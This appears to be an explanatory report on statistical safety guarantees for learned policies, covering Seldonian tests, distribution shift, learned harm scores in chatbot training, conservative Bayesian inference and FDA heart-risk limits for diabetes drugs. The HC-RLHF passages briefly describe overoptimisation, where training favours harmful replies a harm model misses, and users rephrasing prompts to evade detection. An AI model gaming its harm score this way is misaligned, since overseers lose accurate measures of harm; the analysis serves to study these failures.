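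Nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment, so the data never show directly who was harmed. Jin and Egami use the observed outcomes as stand-ins to calculate a p-value for each new person, and treat that person only if the p-value is at most α. A small p-value is evidence that the treatment would not harm that person. In a randomised experiment, the guarantee holds for any sample size and does not depend on a correct model of the outcomes.

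The limit covers everyone the policy assesses, including those it leaves untreated. A policy that treats 10% of people and harms half of those it treats meets a 5% limit, although each treated person has a 50% chance of harm. Patients who want to know their own risk if treated would need a different limit.

### The same 5% limit under each guarantee

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each collect data, run the same learning procedure and use the one policy it returns. The limit on harm is 5%, and where a guarantee also needs a confidence level, that level is 95%. The table compares three invented procedures.

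| What the procedure produces | Average risk at most 5% in at least 95% of hospitals | Risk at most 5% for every patient in at least 95% of hospitals | Average over all hospitals and patients at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2% risk for every patient in 900 hospitals and a 20% risk in 100 | Fails | Fails | Holds (3.8%) |
| A 4% risk for every patient in 960 hospitals and a 60% risk in 40 | Holds | Holds | Fails (6.2%) |
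| In every hospital, a 2% risk for four fifths of patients and 12% for the rest | Holds | Fails | Holds (4.0%) |

The columns correspond to a limit on expected cost with a confidence level, a limit on realised cost, and a conformal average. In the middle column, harm means that a patient's realised cost exceeds the threshold. A δ-safe algorithm would have to meet the limit in the first column for every policy each hospital used while learning.

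The procedure that gives 40 hospitals a 60% risk harms the most people on average, yet it satisfies both guarantees that use a confidence level, because neither depends on how far a policy exceeds the limit. The conformal average does depend on this, but it stays within the limit even with 100 hospitals at four times the limit, because the other 900 are well below it.

A user can get the guarantee in the first column from a conformal average by choosing a much lower α. If more than 5% of hospitals had a risk above 5%, the average risk would be above 0.25%, so a guarantee that the average is at most 0.25% rules this out. If no harm occurred in the calibration data, the basic conformal calculation would then need 399 cases instead of 19, far more than the 59 that a direct test needs.

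### Matching the guarantee to the wording of a limit

A regulator could express a 5% limit in several ways, and each calls for a different guarantee.

| Wording of the limit | Matching guarantee |
|---|---|
| The operator must show with 95% confidence that the system's risk is at most 5% | Seldonian |
| The same must hold at all times, including trials and commissioning | δ-safe exploration |
| In each case, the chance of exceeding a physical limit must be at most 5%, shown with 95% confidence | Realised cost |
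| The probability that the next person is harmed, allowing for uncertainty about the system, must be at most 5% | Conformal average |
| The probability that a person is treated and made worse off by it must be at most 5% | Conformal policy learning |

The 95/95 rule in nuclear safety analysis resembles the realised-cost wording, since it also combines a proportion of outcomes with a confidence level. HSE's limit on the risk of death for an individual member of the public, about 1 in 10,000 a year, is harder to classify. It resembles a conformal average because it is a probability with no confidence level. But an average over everyone living near a plant could hide a much higher risk for the few who live closest, and an average over many plants could hide one plant whose risk is far above the limit. A regulator deciding whether to license a particular plant would have good reason to reject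 both averages.

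## Uncertainty that the confidence level does not cover

An upper confidence bound accounts for sampling error, the chance difference between a finite sample and the source it came from. δ limits how often this error leads the algorithm to return a policy whose risk is above the ceiling. δ does not cover model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the data, the cost measure and the mathematical assumptions fit the real use. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces sampling error but not model uncertainty.

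The Seldonian guarantee protects people only if, at a minimum, the policy runs under the conditions that produced the data, the cost measures the harm, the bound is valid for costs of that kind, the records are correct, and the user has thought of the harms that matter.

### When conditions change

Any method that learns from past records assumes that the future will resemble them. In the policy improvement paper, Thomas and colleagues assume that the environment is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the learner may not see everything that matters, but the probabilities of each starting situation and of each response to an action stay the same over time. Thomas and colleagues state that their guarantees are only approximate if an application does not fit this description exactly.

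How approximate they are depends on what changes. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply to 10% of risky prompts and to 0.1% of ordinary ones, and 5% of prompts are risky. Its overall risk is 0.6%, below a ceiling of 1%. If the share of risky prompts rises to 20%, the overall risk becomes 2.1%, even though the chatbot is the same. The risk exceeds the ceiling when more than about 9% of prompts are risky.

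In their work on language models, Chittepu and colleagues base their guarantee on the assumption that prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in training. They warn that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common, and that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. Deploying a policy can itself cause such changes. For example, once a lender starts using a model to assess loan applications, applicants may change what they write on their forms.

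One response is to retrain often, and Thomas and colleagues note that companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day for this reason. But each new policy needs its own safety test and its own share of δ. If a policy is updated daily for a year with a 1% ceiling on the risk of harm, keeping the overall chance of an error at 5% would require 886 fresh episodes without harm for each day's candidate. That is feasible for a large website but not for a patient who contributes one episode a day.

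Low ceilings make the problem worse because they need more data, which usually takes longer to collect. A patient's response to insulin can change with illness, exercise or weight. Ten months of records, the minimum for a 1% ceiling, may therefore include periods when the patient responded differently. Collecting records for longer reduces the sampling error but makes it less plausible that the response stayed the same.

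### Guarantees for a known kind of change

In the supplement to the *Science* paper, Thomas and colleagues left open whether confidence bounds could still give guarantees when future data differ slightly from past data. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) shows that they can for one kind of change. It assumes that the proportions of certain groups may change after training but that the distribution within each group stays the same. Its algorithms, called Shifty, need no data from the new conditions. The user only has to state the new proportions, or a range for each.

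Shifty chooses a candidate and tests it on held-out data as usual, except that it gives each record a weight. In the simplest case, the weight is the new share of the record's group divided by its old share. If risky prompts go from 5% to 8% of all prompts, each risky prompt gets a weight of 1.6 and each ordinary one a weight of 0.97. When the user gives ranges for the new shares, Shifty searches them for the shares that produce the highest upper bound, and it returns the candidate only if that bound is acceptable.

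The table applies this test to the chatbot. It assumes 20,000 held-out prompts, with 100 harmful replies to the 1,000 risky prompts and 19 to the 19,000 ordinary ones. The bounds come from Student's t.

| Risky prompts in use | Estimated risk | 95% upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (as in the data) | 0.60% | 0.68% |
| 7% | 0.79% | 0.91% |
| 8% | 0.89% | 1.03% |
| 20% | 2.08% | 2.41% |

If the user expects between 3% and 7% of prompts to be risky, the chatbot passes the test for a 1% risk ceiling. If the range goes up to 8%, it fails. Its estimated risk is still below the ceiling, but the larger weights make the estimate too imprecise to pass. An ordinary safety test would use only the first row.

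Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Brazilian student records and on data about 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. In the census experiment, the algorithms predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The constraint limited differences between races, while the proportions of men and women changed between training and deployment. Earlier methods, including Seldonian algorithms, sometimes returned models that broke the constraint after the change, but Shifty did not. The researchers drew both the training and the deployment data from a fixed population in known proportions, so the change always matched what the user had declared. This is a sensible way to check the mathematics, but it doesn't show whether real users can predict the right range.

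The assumption that each group stays the same internally can also fail. If users learn to rephrase risky requests and the rate of harmful replies to them rises from 10% to 25%, the chatbot's overall risk rises to 1.3%, even though risky prompts are still 5% of the total. Reweighting the old data cannot reveal this increase. Giguere and colleagues state that their guarantee may fail if this assumption is false or if the user's ranges are wrong.

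Past data alone cannot rule out a sudden change tomorrow, so any method for environments that change over time has to assume something about how they change, for example that they do so gradually.

### A score in place of the harm

In HC-RLHF, the ceiling applies to a learned harm score. The proof by Chittepu and colleagues requires the held-out scores to be unbiased estimates of the expected score. They are unbiased because the same harm model defines both. The proof does not depend on whether people would consider the responses harmful, so it would also hold for a harm model that was often wrong.

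The earlier method, Safe RLHF, trains its harm model with extra terms that raise the scores of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out, so a score of 0 has no fixed meaning. They still treat responses with scores above 0 as harmful when they compare the methods.

To see the effect of such errors, suppose a simpler harm model labels each reply as harmful or harmless, never flags a harmless reply, and misses a fifth of the harmful ones. A 1% ceiling on flagged replies then allows up to 1.25% of replies to be harmful. A chatbot that gives harmful replies 1.2% of the time exceeds the intended ceiling, but the model flags only 0.96% of its replies. The table shows how often this chatbot would pass a safety test that uses the exact binomial bound with δ = 0.05.

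| Held-out replies | Chance that the chatbot passes |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 35% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% |

If the cost were correct, more data would make this chatbot less likely to pass. Here, more data makes a mistaken pass almost certain, because a large test can reliably confirm that the rate of flagged replies is below 1%. Lowering δ only slightly increases the amount of data needed for this to happen.

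A user who knows that the harm model misses a fifth of harmful replies can lower the ceiling on flagged replies to 0.8%. But the miss rate is also an estimate, and it may change during training. Chittepu and colleagues describe overoptimisation, in which training against a learned reward keeps improving the score while the responses get worse. They discuss it for helpfulness, but the same could happen with harm. Training favours replies that the harm model scores as harmless, including harmful ones that it misses. If the miss rate rose from one fifth to three fifths, a flagged rate of 1% would mean that 2.5% of replies were harmful.

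A more direct check is to have people judge a random sample of the trained chatbot's own replies. For a 1% ceiling, this takes at least 299 judgements, which is little work compared with training the model. The reviewers may also miss some harm, but the training did not select for replies that fool them.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) treats errors like these as one general problem, in which the reward a learner observes may be a biased estimate of the true reward. For example, a robot that learns its supervisor's wishes by watching may misread one action as a wish to stay in a certain situation, and so greatly overestimate how desirable that situation is. Such errors do not average out, so with more data, a confidence interval based on the wrong reward narrows around the wrong value.

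### Approximate bounds and incorrect records

In the policy improvement paper, Thomas and colleagues use "semi-safe" for roughly what they later called quasi-Seldonian algorithms. They argue that assuming a normal distribution may be a minor error compared with assuming that the environment never changes. The examples above support this. In the 1,000-episode test, using Student's t raised the error rate from the permitted 5% to 6.6%. But if risky prompts rose from 5% to 20%, every chatbot like the one in the example would exceed the ceiling.

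The supplement to the *Science* paper also warns against making a quasi-Seldonian algorithm Seldonian in name only, for example by declaring that it is only for problems in which the average cost is normally distributed. The theorem would then be correct, but users would still apply the algorithm to problems where the condition is only roughly true. The main theorem for HC-RLHF comes close to this, because its full guarantee assumes that the scores are normally distributed. Chittepu and colleagues state the assumption openly and also offer a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality. With 4,000 held-out responses, the normal approximation is probably good, so the assumption matters less than the quality of the harm model.

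Corrupted data can also void the guarantee. Ozisik and Thomas (2020) found in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that some Seldonian methods are extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted data points. They propose a more robust algorithm for users who can bound the number of such points.

### Harms that nobody listed

A Seldonian algorithm limits only the harms that the user defines. The user can add a second constraint to cover a known harm, such as the high blood sugar in the diabetes study. A harm that nobody has thought of is harder to address, and Thomas and colleagues leave it outside their framework.

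NeurIPS's meta-review of *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) suggests telling casual readers that a mathematical guarantee does not replace a field's own safety requirements, and that a diabetes treatment would still need medical oversight.

Users can at least define harm broadly. If the cost is 1 on any day when at least one of twenty listed harms occurs, meeting a 1% ceiling takes 299 harmless days, the same as for a single harm. The ceiling then applies to the combined risk of all twenty. A doctor could go further and count as harmful every day that looks wrong for any reason.

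Such a cost can cover harms that nobody listed, but only if they are visible in the records. A blood sugar record, for example, does not show weight gain, and it ends long before high blood sugar would damage the eyes or kidneys. The doctor must also review each day of records in the held-out set, so this approach is practical for hundreds of episodes but not for millions.

### Levels of uncertainty analysis

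Risk analysts have long dealt with more than sampling error. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) describes six levels of sophistication in treating uncertainty. A full analysis has two tiers, one for randomness in the world and one for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge.

Unlike a best estimate, a confidence bound on a policy's risk accounts for chance variation in the data. It is still less than a full analysis, because it takes one set of assumptions as given without assessing how likely they are to be true. Lowering δ makes the bound stricter but does not account for uncertainty about those assumptions.

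For the chatbot, a simple two-tier analysis might start by asking experts what share of prompts will be risky next year. Suppose they give a 60% probability that the share will stay at 5%, a 30% probability that it will be 8%, and a 10% probability that it will be 20%. The chatbot's risk would be 0.6%, 0.9% or 2.1% respectively. It therefore has a 10% probability of exceeding the 1% ceiling, which the standard safety test leaves out because it covers only the case in which nothing changes. That probability remains even if the test data are so plentiful that sampling error is negligible.

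The 10% figure is only as reliable as the experts' judgement. Paté-Cornell says that turning evidence and expert judgement into probabilities is unavoidable and difficult. She adds that an in-depth treatment can be complex and costly, and discusses when it is worth doing. Her example of a recent method comes from seismic hazard analysis.

The National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) similarly concludes that most environmental decisions involve uncertainty about the model as well as its parameters, so analysts have to combine statistics with expert judgement. A Seldonian algorithm automates only the statistical part.

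### Why a smaller δ helps so little

Let q be the probability that at least one of the assumptions is wrong. A cautious user might suppose that the policy exceeds the ceiling whenever this happens. The probability of getting a policy above the ceiling is then at most

q + (1 − q) × δ

The table uses q = 5% and a risk ceiling of 1%.

| δ | Harmless episodes needed | Largest chance of a policy above the ceiling, if all assumptions are true | The same, with a 5% chance of a wrong assumption |
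|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 299 | 5% | 9.75% |
| 0.01 | 459 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 0.001 | 688 | 0.1% | 5.10% |
| 0.0001 | 917 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 makes the stated error probability fifty times smaller, but the total error probability falls by less than half. Nearly all of the remaining 5.1% comes from the chance that the assumptions are wrong, so a user who requires 99.9% confidence has good reason to be only about 95% confident.

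A 5% chance of a wrong assumption is not especially pessimistic. If someone is 99% sure of each of the five conditions at the start of this section, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 5%. Being 99% sure of each would be optimistic for a new chatbot whose users try to get around its limits.

This calculation mixes two kinds of probability, since q is a judgement and δ is a limit on a frequency. It is also deliberately cautious, because a policy may stay below the ceiling even if an assumption is wrong. If it did so in half of those cases, wrong assumptions would still contribute 2.5 percentage points to the probability of exceeding the ceiling, which is 25 times a δ of 0.001.

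A smaller δ adds a little protection against wrong assumptions, because it forces the estimated risk further below the ceiling. With 20,000 held-out prompts, the highest estimate that passes a 1% ceiling drops from about 0.89% at δ = 0.05 to 0.80% at δ = 0.001. In the chatbot example, the rise in risky prompts from 5% to 8% increased the risk by half, so this margin would be far too small to cover it. The margin also shrinks as the sample grows. With two million prompts, the highest passing estimates are 0.99% and 0.98%.

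A lower ceiling provides a margin that does not shrink. If the user tests against 0.5% instead of 1%, a policy that truly meets the stricter ceiling would exceed 1% only if its risk more than doubled in use. At δ = 0.05, the stricter test takes 598 harmless episodes, fewer than the 688 needed to keep the 1% ceiling and lower δ to 0.001.

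## From a confidence level to a probability of harm

Someone deciding whether to use a particular policy wants to know how likely its risk is to exceed the ceiling and how likely the policy is to harm someone. The ceiling and δ do not give either probability, even if every assumption behind the guarantee holds.

### How many returned policies are above the ceiling

δ limits the share of policies above the ceiling among all runs, including those that return nothing. A user who has received a policy cares only about the runs that return one.

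Suppose 1,000 hospitals run the same algorithm with δ = 0.05. In 900 of them, the candidate's true risk is just above the ceiling, and these candidates pass the safety test 5% of the time. In the other 100, the candidate's true risk is within the ceiling, but the candidate passes only 20% of the time because the held-out set is small.

| Candidate's true risk | Hospitals | Candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|
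| Just above the ceiling | 900 | 45 |
| Within the ceiling | 100 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 65 |

The guarantee holds because only 4.5% of the runs return a policy above the ceiling. But 45 of the 65 returned policies (69%) are above it. Similarly, when screening for a rare disease, most positive results can be false even if the test rarely errs on healthy people.

The share depends on how many candidates are safe and how often the safe ones pass. If half the candidates were safe, it would fall to 20%. If only 100 were safe but they passed 95% of the time, it would be 32%. A better search helps find more safe candidates, and more held-out data helps them pass more often. A user who knows only δ cannot calculate the share.

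Policies with a risk far above the ceiling pass the test much less often than those just above it, which counts in favour of the guarantee. The next table shows this for the earlier test, with 1,000 held-out episodes, a 1% ceiling and at most four harmful events allowed.

| True risk | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1.5% | 0.08% |
| 2% | 0.0015% |

Most returned policies that exceed the ceiling therefore exceed it only slightly. If the 45 bad policies in the example have a true risk of about 1% and the 20 good ones have one of 0.67%, the average risk of the returned policies is about 0.9%, which is below the ceiling.

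This defence fails if the cost measure misses much of the harm, because policies far above the ceiling then pass more often too.

### The total probability of harm

Suppose the ceiling is 1 in 10,000, and there is a 5% chance that the policy is above it. Since neither number limits how far above, the policy could in the worst case cause harm in every episode. The total probability of harm in the next episode is then

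0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 = 5.01%

This is about 500 times the ceiling, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance. Lowering the ceiling to 1 in a million would reduce the total only to 5.0001%.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, derive this bound for computer systems in safety-critical roles. An expert claims that a system's probability of failure is below y, but has a doubt x that the claim is true. If the expert will say nothing more, the most pessimistic reading is that the failure probability is y if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The total is then

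x + y − xy

Here x is a degree of belief about one system, whereas δ is a limit on how often a procedure errs, so the two are not interchangeable. In the hospital example, δ was 5%, but someone who knew how the candidates were distributed would put the probability that a returned policy was unsafe at 69%.

Doubt and the claimed failure probability enter the formula in the same way, so both must be smaller than the total the user wants. Bloomfield and colleagues had seen safety cases in which engineers argued with high confidence for a strong claim and then treated a claim ten times weaker as certain. To justify a total of 1 in 1,000 this way, an expert would need 99.91% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. For a total of 1 in 100,000, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence, which nobody would find credible.

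The worst case is extreme, because few policies would cause harm every time. If the user could be sure the risk was at most 100 times the ceiling, the total in the first example would fall from 5.01% to 0.06%. Bloomfield and colleagues mention such an assumption but consider it harder to defend.

Doubt can matter even without such an extreme assumption. In one of their examples, an expert's beliefs follow a log-normal distribution, with a long tail of high values. The expert thinks a failure probability of 0.003 is most likely and is 67% confident that it is below 0.01. The tail raises the average to 0.01, more than three times the most likely value. They also asked 12 specialists to assess a real safety function. The group was about 90% confident that its failure probability was below 0.01, yet the group's beliefs implied an overall failure probability of about 0.01.

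The safety test makes the worst case unlikely. With a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 and δ = 0.05, a candidate must complete 29,956 episodes without harm to pass. A policy with true risk p passes with probability (1 − p)²⁹⁹⁵⁶, so the chance that it passes and then causes harm in the next episode is p(1 − p)²⁹⁹⁵⁶. This is at most about 1 in 81,000 for any p. If nothing harmful happens after a refusal, the same limit applies to the overall chance of harm in the next episode, counting both runs that pass and runs that are refused.

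This figure, however, like δ, includes the runs that return no policy. Someone who already has a policy needs a probability that accounts for the test result, and calculating it requires a prior.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Experts can rarely justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible level of risk. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only part of one, such as 95% confidence that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and CBI reports the worst result that any of them could give after being updated on the test data.

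Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, worked out the answer for a system that has run n times without failure. The worst prior has only two possible risks. It gives probability 1 − x to y, the highest risk that fits the expert's claim, and probability x to a higher risk z. The total probability of harm is then

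[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx]

The method picks the z that maximizes this quantity. Before any testing, that is z = 1. After even one harmless episode, z cannot be 1, because a policy that always causes harm would have caused harm in that episode. A very high z is now implausible, while a z close to y adds little harm, so the maximizing z lies in between.

With y = 1 in 10,000 and x = 5% as before, the worst z after 100 harmless episodes is about 1%. A policy with that risk would complete 100 harmless episodes only 36% of the time, so the probability that the policy exceeds the risk limit falls from 5% to 1.9%. The total probability of harm is 1.9% of 1% plus 98.1% of 1 in 10,000, or about 2.9 in 10,000. The table gives the totals for other amounts of testing.

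| Harmless episodes after the expert's statement | Largest total probability of harm in the next episode |
|---|---|
| 0 | 501 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 19 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 2.9 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.02 in 10,000 |

By themselves, 100 harmless episodes are far too few to show that a policy's risk is as low as 1 in 10,000. But they make it unlikely that the policy is very dangerous, and very dangerous policies accounted for almost all of the original 5%.

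The method depends heavily on the expert's 95%. That figure has to come from separate evidence, such as analysis of the design or experience with similar systems, because using the same episodes for both the prior and the update would count them twice.

The total also never falls below y, however long the harmless record. Bishop and colleagues show that it can fall below y if the expert gives some probability to the system being free of faults. In one of their examples, y is 5 in 10,000 and x is 5%. After 1,000 harmless runs, the total is 5.2 in 10,000, but it drops to 1.9 in 10,000 if the expert initially gave a 50% probability to the system being fault-free. That probability may be reasonable for a simple program that engineers have formally verified, but it is much less plausible for a learned insulin policy.

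CBI can also produce a confidence level instead of a total. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, calculated how far automated cars must drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. Human drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. The classical method requires 275 million miles. With CBI, the distance depends on how confident the assessor was beforehand that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers.

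| Method | Earlier confidence that the cars are 100 times safer | Miles without a fatality |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Not used | 275 million |
| CBI | 90% | 69 million |
| CBI | 10% | 476 million |

The shorter distance requires the assessor to be 90% confident in a rate of about one fatality per 9 billion miles, which no feasible road test could show. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from verifying simpler safety subsystems, such as ones that bring the car to a stop.

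A worst-case prior is conservative only for the claim it was calculated for. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for the probability that software will handle its next m tasks without failure, including when some tests failed. Salako and Muhammad point out that the worst prior for this probability differs from the worst prior for a confidence bound, so the assessor has to repeat the calculation for each claim.

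These results still assume independent episodes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* drops this assumption, and the 2022 paper finds that more failure-free runs can eventually reduce the worst-case confidence. This can happen because, if failures come in rare bursts, an unsafe system may produce a very long failure-free record between them.

The records also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should. If the log records that the monitor failed but not in which way, even an analysis meant to be cautious can give dangerously optimistic results.

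### One set of data, many pairs

With the same data, a higher confidence level gives a higher ceiling on the probability of harm. The table shows three confidence levels and their ceilings, calculated with the exact binomial bound, for a policy that caused four harmful events in 1,000 episodes.

| δ | Confidence level | Lowest ceiling the policy meets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.67% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.91% |
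| 0.01 | 99% | 1.16% |

Reports of "below 0.67%" and "below 1.16%" rest on the same evidence, though the first sounds safer. A Bayesian who started with a uniform prior would put the total probability of harm in the next episode at 0.5% in all three cases.

With 1,000 held-out episodes, the three pairs give the same test because each allows up to four harmful events. They diverge as the data grow. With 100,000 episodes, the first pair allows an estimated risk of up to about 0.65%, and the third allows up to about 1.08%. With plenty of data, the ceiling therefore matters much more than δ.

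The user has to choose the risk limit and the confidence level before seeing the result, because any candidate would pass if the user could keep lowering the confidence level afterwards. For example, a candidate with four harmful events fails a 1% limit at 99% confidence but passes it at 97%.

The licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s involved a similar trade. Bishop and colleagues recount that the software in the reactor's main protection system was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and later testing supported that figure with high confidence. Changing the ceiling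 was legitimate because the review justified the new figure by what the plant needed, although nobody had stated how much confidence either figure required.

### Choosing δ

A smaller δ reduces the chance of returning a policy whose risk is above the ceiling but increases the chance of refusing a safe one. The table shows both probabilities for a 1% ceiling and 1,000 held-out episodes.

| δ | Harmful events allowed | Chance that a policy just above the ceiling passes | Chance that a policy with a 0.5% risk fails |
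|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 13% | 24% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 2.9% | 56% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.3% | 88% |

The right balance depends on how bad each error is. If wrongly accepting a policy is 19 times as bad as wrongly refusing one, accepting is the better choice only when the probability that the policy is above the ceiling is less than 5%. If wrongly accepting is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. These thresholds apply to the probability that a particular policy is above the ceiling, so they are only a rough guide to δ, but a user who chooses 0.05 or 0.01 is making the same kind of judgement about how much worse one error is than the other.

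Refusing a candidate has serious consequences when the present policy is dangerous, as in the earlier example, where it causes harm in 2% of episodes. Replacing it with a candidate whose risk is 1.2% would break the 1% ceiling but still prevent eight harmful episodes in every 1,000, so a strict δ would do more harm than good. If the present policy causes harm in only 0.1% of episodes and the new one is merely more convenient, refusing has little downside and a strict δ makes sense.

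More data can reduce both errors, so the cost of collecting it matters too. A study group on computer safety in the British nuclear industry discussed a principle for this. Operators already had to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, and the principle would also require them to be as confident as reasonably practicable that they had done so. According to Bishop and colleagues, the idea had not been adopted by 2011.

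The harm from exceeding the ceiling also depends on how quickly someone would notice. With a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 and a 5% chance that the policy causes harm in every episode, the expected number of harmful events in 10,000 episodes is about 501. If the operator withdraws the policy after the third harmful event, the expected number is at most 1.1. A user who can monitor a policy this closely can reasonably accept a larger δ.

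Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a related approach for automated cars. The operator starts with a small deployment, which limits the harm while little is known, and expands it as safe driving strengthens the conservative predictions. This works when each harm is visible and bearable on its own, but it offers little protection against a disaster such as an explosion at a chemical plant.

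## Regulators that state a limit and a confidence level

Some safety rules have almost the same form as a Seldonian constraint. The regulator sets a numerical limit, and the applicant must show from data, at a stated confidence level, that the true value is within it. The table restates four such rules in the terms used for learned policies.

| Rule | Ceiling | δ | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
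| US guidance on diabetes drugs, 2008 to 2020 | 1.8 times the heart risk of the comparison group before approval, 1.3 times in the longer run | 0.025 | No approval yet, or another trial |
| US practice for emergency cooling of nuclear reactors | A 5% chance that the fuel overheats in a given accident | 0.05 | A new analysis, a changed design or restricted operation |
| IEC 61508, failure data for hardware | A target failure rate for the whole system | At most 0.3, for each component's data | More data or a better system |
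| US guidance on hazardous waste sites | A cancer risk of between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 | 0.05, for the average concentration only | More sampling or a cleanup |

The drug guidance applies the confidence level to the final comparison between two groups of patients, while the other three rules apply it to only one step of a longer calculation.

### Heart risk of diabetes drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts lower blood sugar as evidence that a drug for type 2 diabetes works, because lowering blood sugar should reduce complications. But a drug can lower blood sugar and still harm the heart. FDA (2018), a background paper for the agency's advisers, describes the findings that raised this concern. In pooled trials of muraglitazar, 35 of 2,374 patients (1.47%) died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 (0.67%) in the comparison groups. A combined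 analysis of 42 trials of another drug, rosiglitazone, suggested that it increased heart attacks by 43%.

In July 2008, the FDA asked an advisory committee how companies should assess this risk. Most members thought it reasonable to require an upper bound of 1.2 to 1.4 on the ratio between the risk with the new drug and the risk in the comparison group. The agency set out its own limits that December in FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008). Companies were to calculate a two-sided 95% confidence interval for the ratio, and the next step depended on its upper end:

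- At 1.8 or above, the company needed more data before applying for approval, if necessary from a large safety trial.
- Between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug if its benefits justified the risks, but would generally require a trial after approval to bring the upper end below 1.3.
- Below 1.3, the company would generally not need a further trial.

A two-sided 95% interval misses the true value 2.5% of the time on each side. A harmful drug can pass only if the interval's upper end is below the true value, so in Seldonian terms δ is 0.025, not 0.05.

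The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of heart attacks, strokes and other events in the trial. If the two groups are the same size, the upper end is approximately

r × e^(3.92/√E)

where r is the estimated ratio and E is the number of events in both groups together. The table applies this formula to some invented trials.

| Events | Estimated ratio | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
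| 40 | 1.0 | 0.54 to 1.86 | Too little data for approval |
| 122 | 1.0 | 0.70 to 1.43 | Meets 1.8, needs a later trial |
| 611 | 1.0 | 0.85 to 1.17 | Meets both limits |
| 611 | 1.5 | 1.28 to 1.76 | Meets 1.8, but the estimate is worrying |
| 1,300 | 1.15 | 1.03 to 1.28 | Meets both limits, although the drug appears to raise the risk |

In the fourth trial, a Seldonian safety test would pass the drug because the test uses only the upper bound. The FDA wanted companies to consider the estimate too, and used this case as an example. It said an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper bound below 1.8. The fifth trial shows that the limit of 1.3 allows some extra risk. Its interval lies entirely above 1, so the drug probably raises the risk of heart problems, but by less than 30%.

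A trial of a drug with no effect on heart risk needs about 122 events to have a 90% chance of meeting the limit of 1.8, and about 611 for the same chance of meeting 1.3. Semaglutide's maker planned its pre-approval trial, SUSTAIN-6, to run until there were at least 122 events. Few earlier development programmes came close to that number. The programmes for three drugs that the FDA reviewed in 2008 recorded 40, 38 and 18 events. With equal groups and an estimated ratio of 1, none of the three would have met even the limit of 1.8. Their later outcome trials recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621 events.

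### What the FDA required beside the interval

The confidence level accounts for chance differences between the groups in a trial, but not for the possibility that the trial enrolled the wrong patients, ended too soon or counted events badly. The FDA addressed these problems with separate requirements. Companies were to include older patients and those with advanced disease or poor kidney function, and their trials would probably need to last at least two years instead of the usual three to six months. An independent committee would decide which events counted, without knowing which treatment each patient had received.

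In the original trials of saxagliptin, 3% to 13% of patients had a history of coronary artery disease, while nearly 80% of patients in its outcome trial had established cardiovascular disease. With enough patients, a safety test on the first group could have given a narrow confidence interval and still missed a harm that mainly affects the second group.

The limit is also relative, so the absolute harm it allows depends on the patients' baseline risk. About 7.4% of the patients in the saxagliptin trial had an event during roughly two years. A 30% increase would mean about two more events per 100 such patients, but about two more per 1,000 patients like those in the muraglitazar comparison groups.

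Refusing a drug, the equivalent of No Solution Found, was relatively safe because patients with type 2 diabetes usually had other treatments. The FDA did not extend the guidance to type 1 diabetes, where patients cannot wait for insulin and a long study of heart risk may not be practical.

The guidance resembles a Seldonian algorithm less closely in how it treated data. It let a company combine early and late trials in one analysis, although companies often use early trials to help choose the dose. This resembles testing a candidate on some of the data used to find it. The bias is probably small, since companies usually choose doses for their effect on blood sugar and early trials contain few heart events.

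A company whose drug failed the test could also run a new trial, combine its data with the earlier data, and recalculate the interval. If the company tests once with half the data and again with all of it, a drug whose true risk is exactly at the limit has about a 4% chance of passing at least once, instead of 2.5%, unless the company makes each test stricter.

### What the trials found, and why the FDA withdrew the limits

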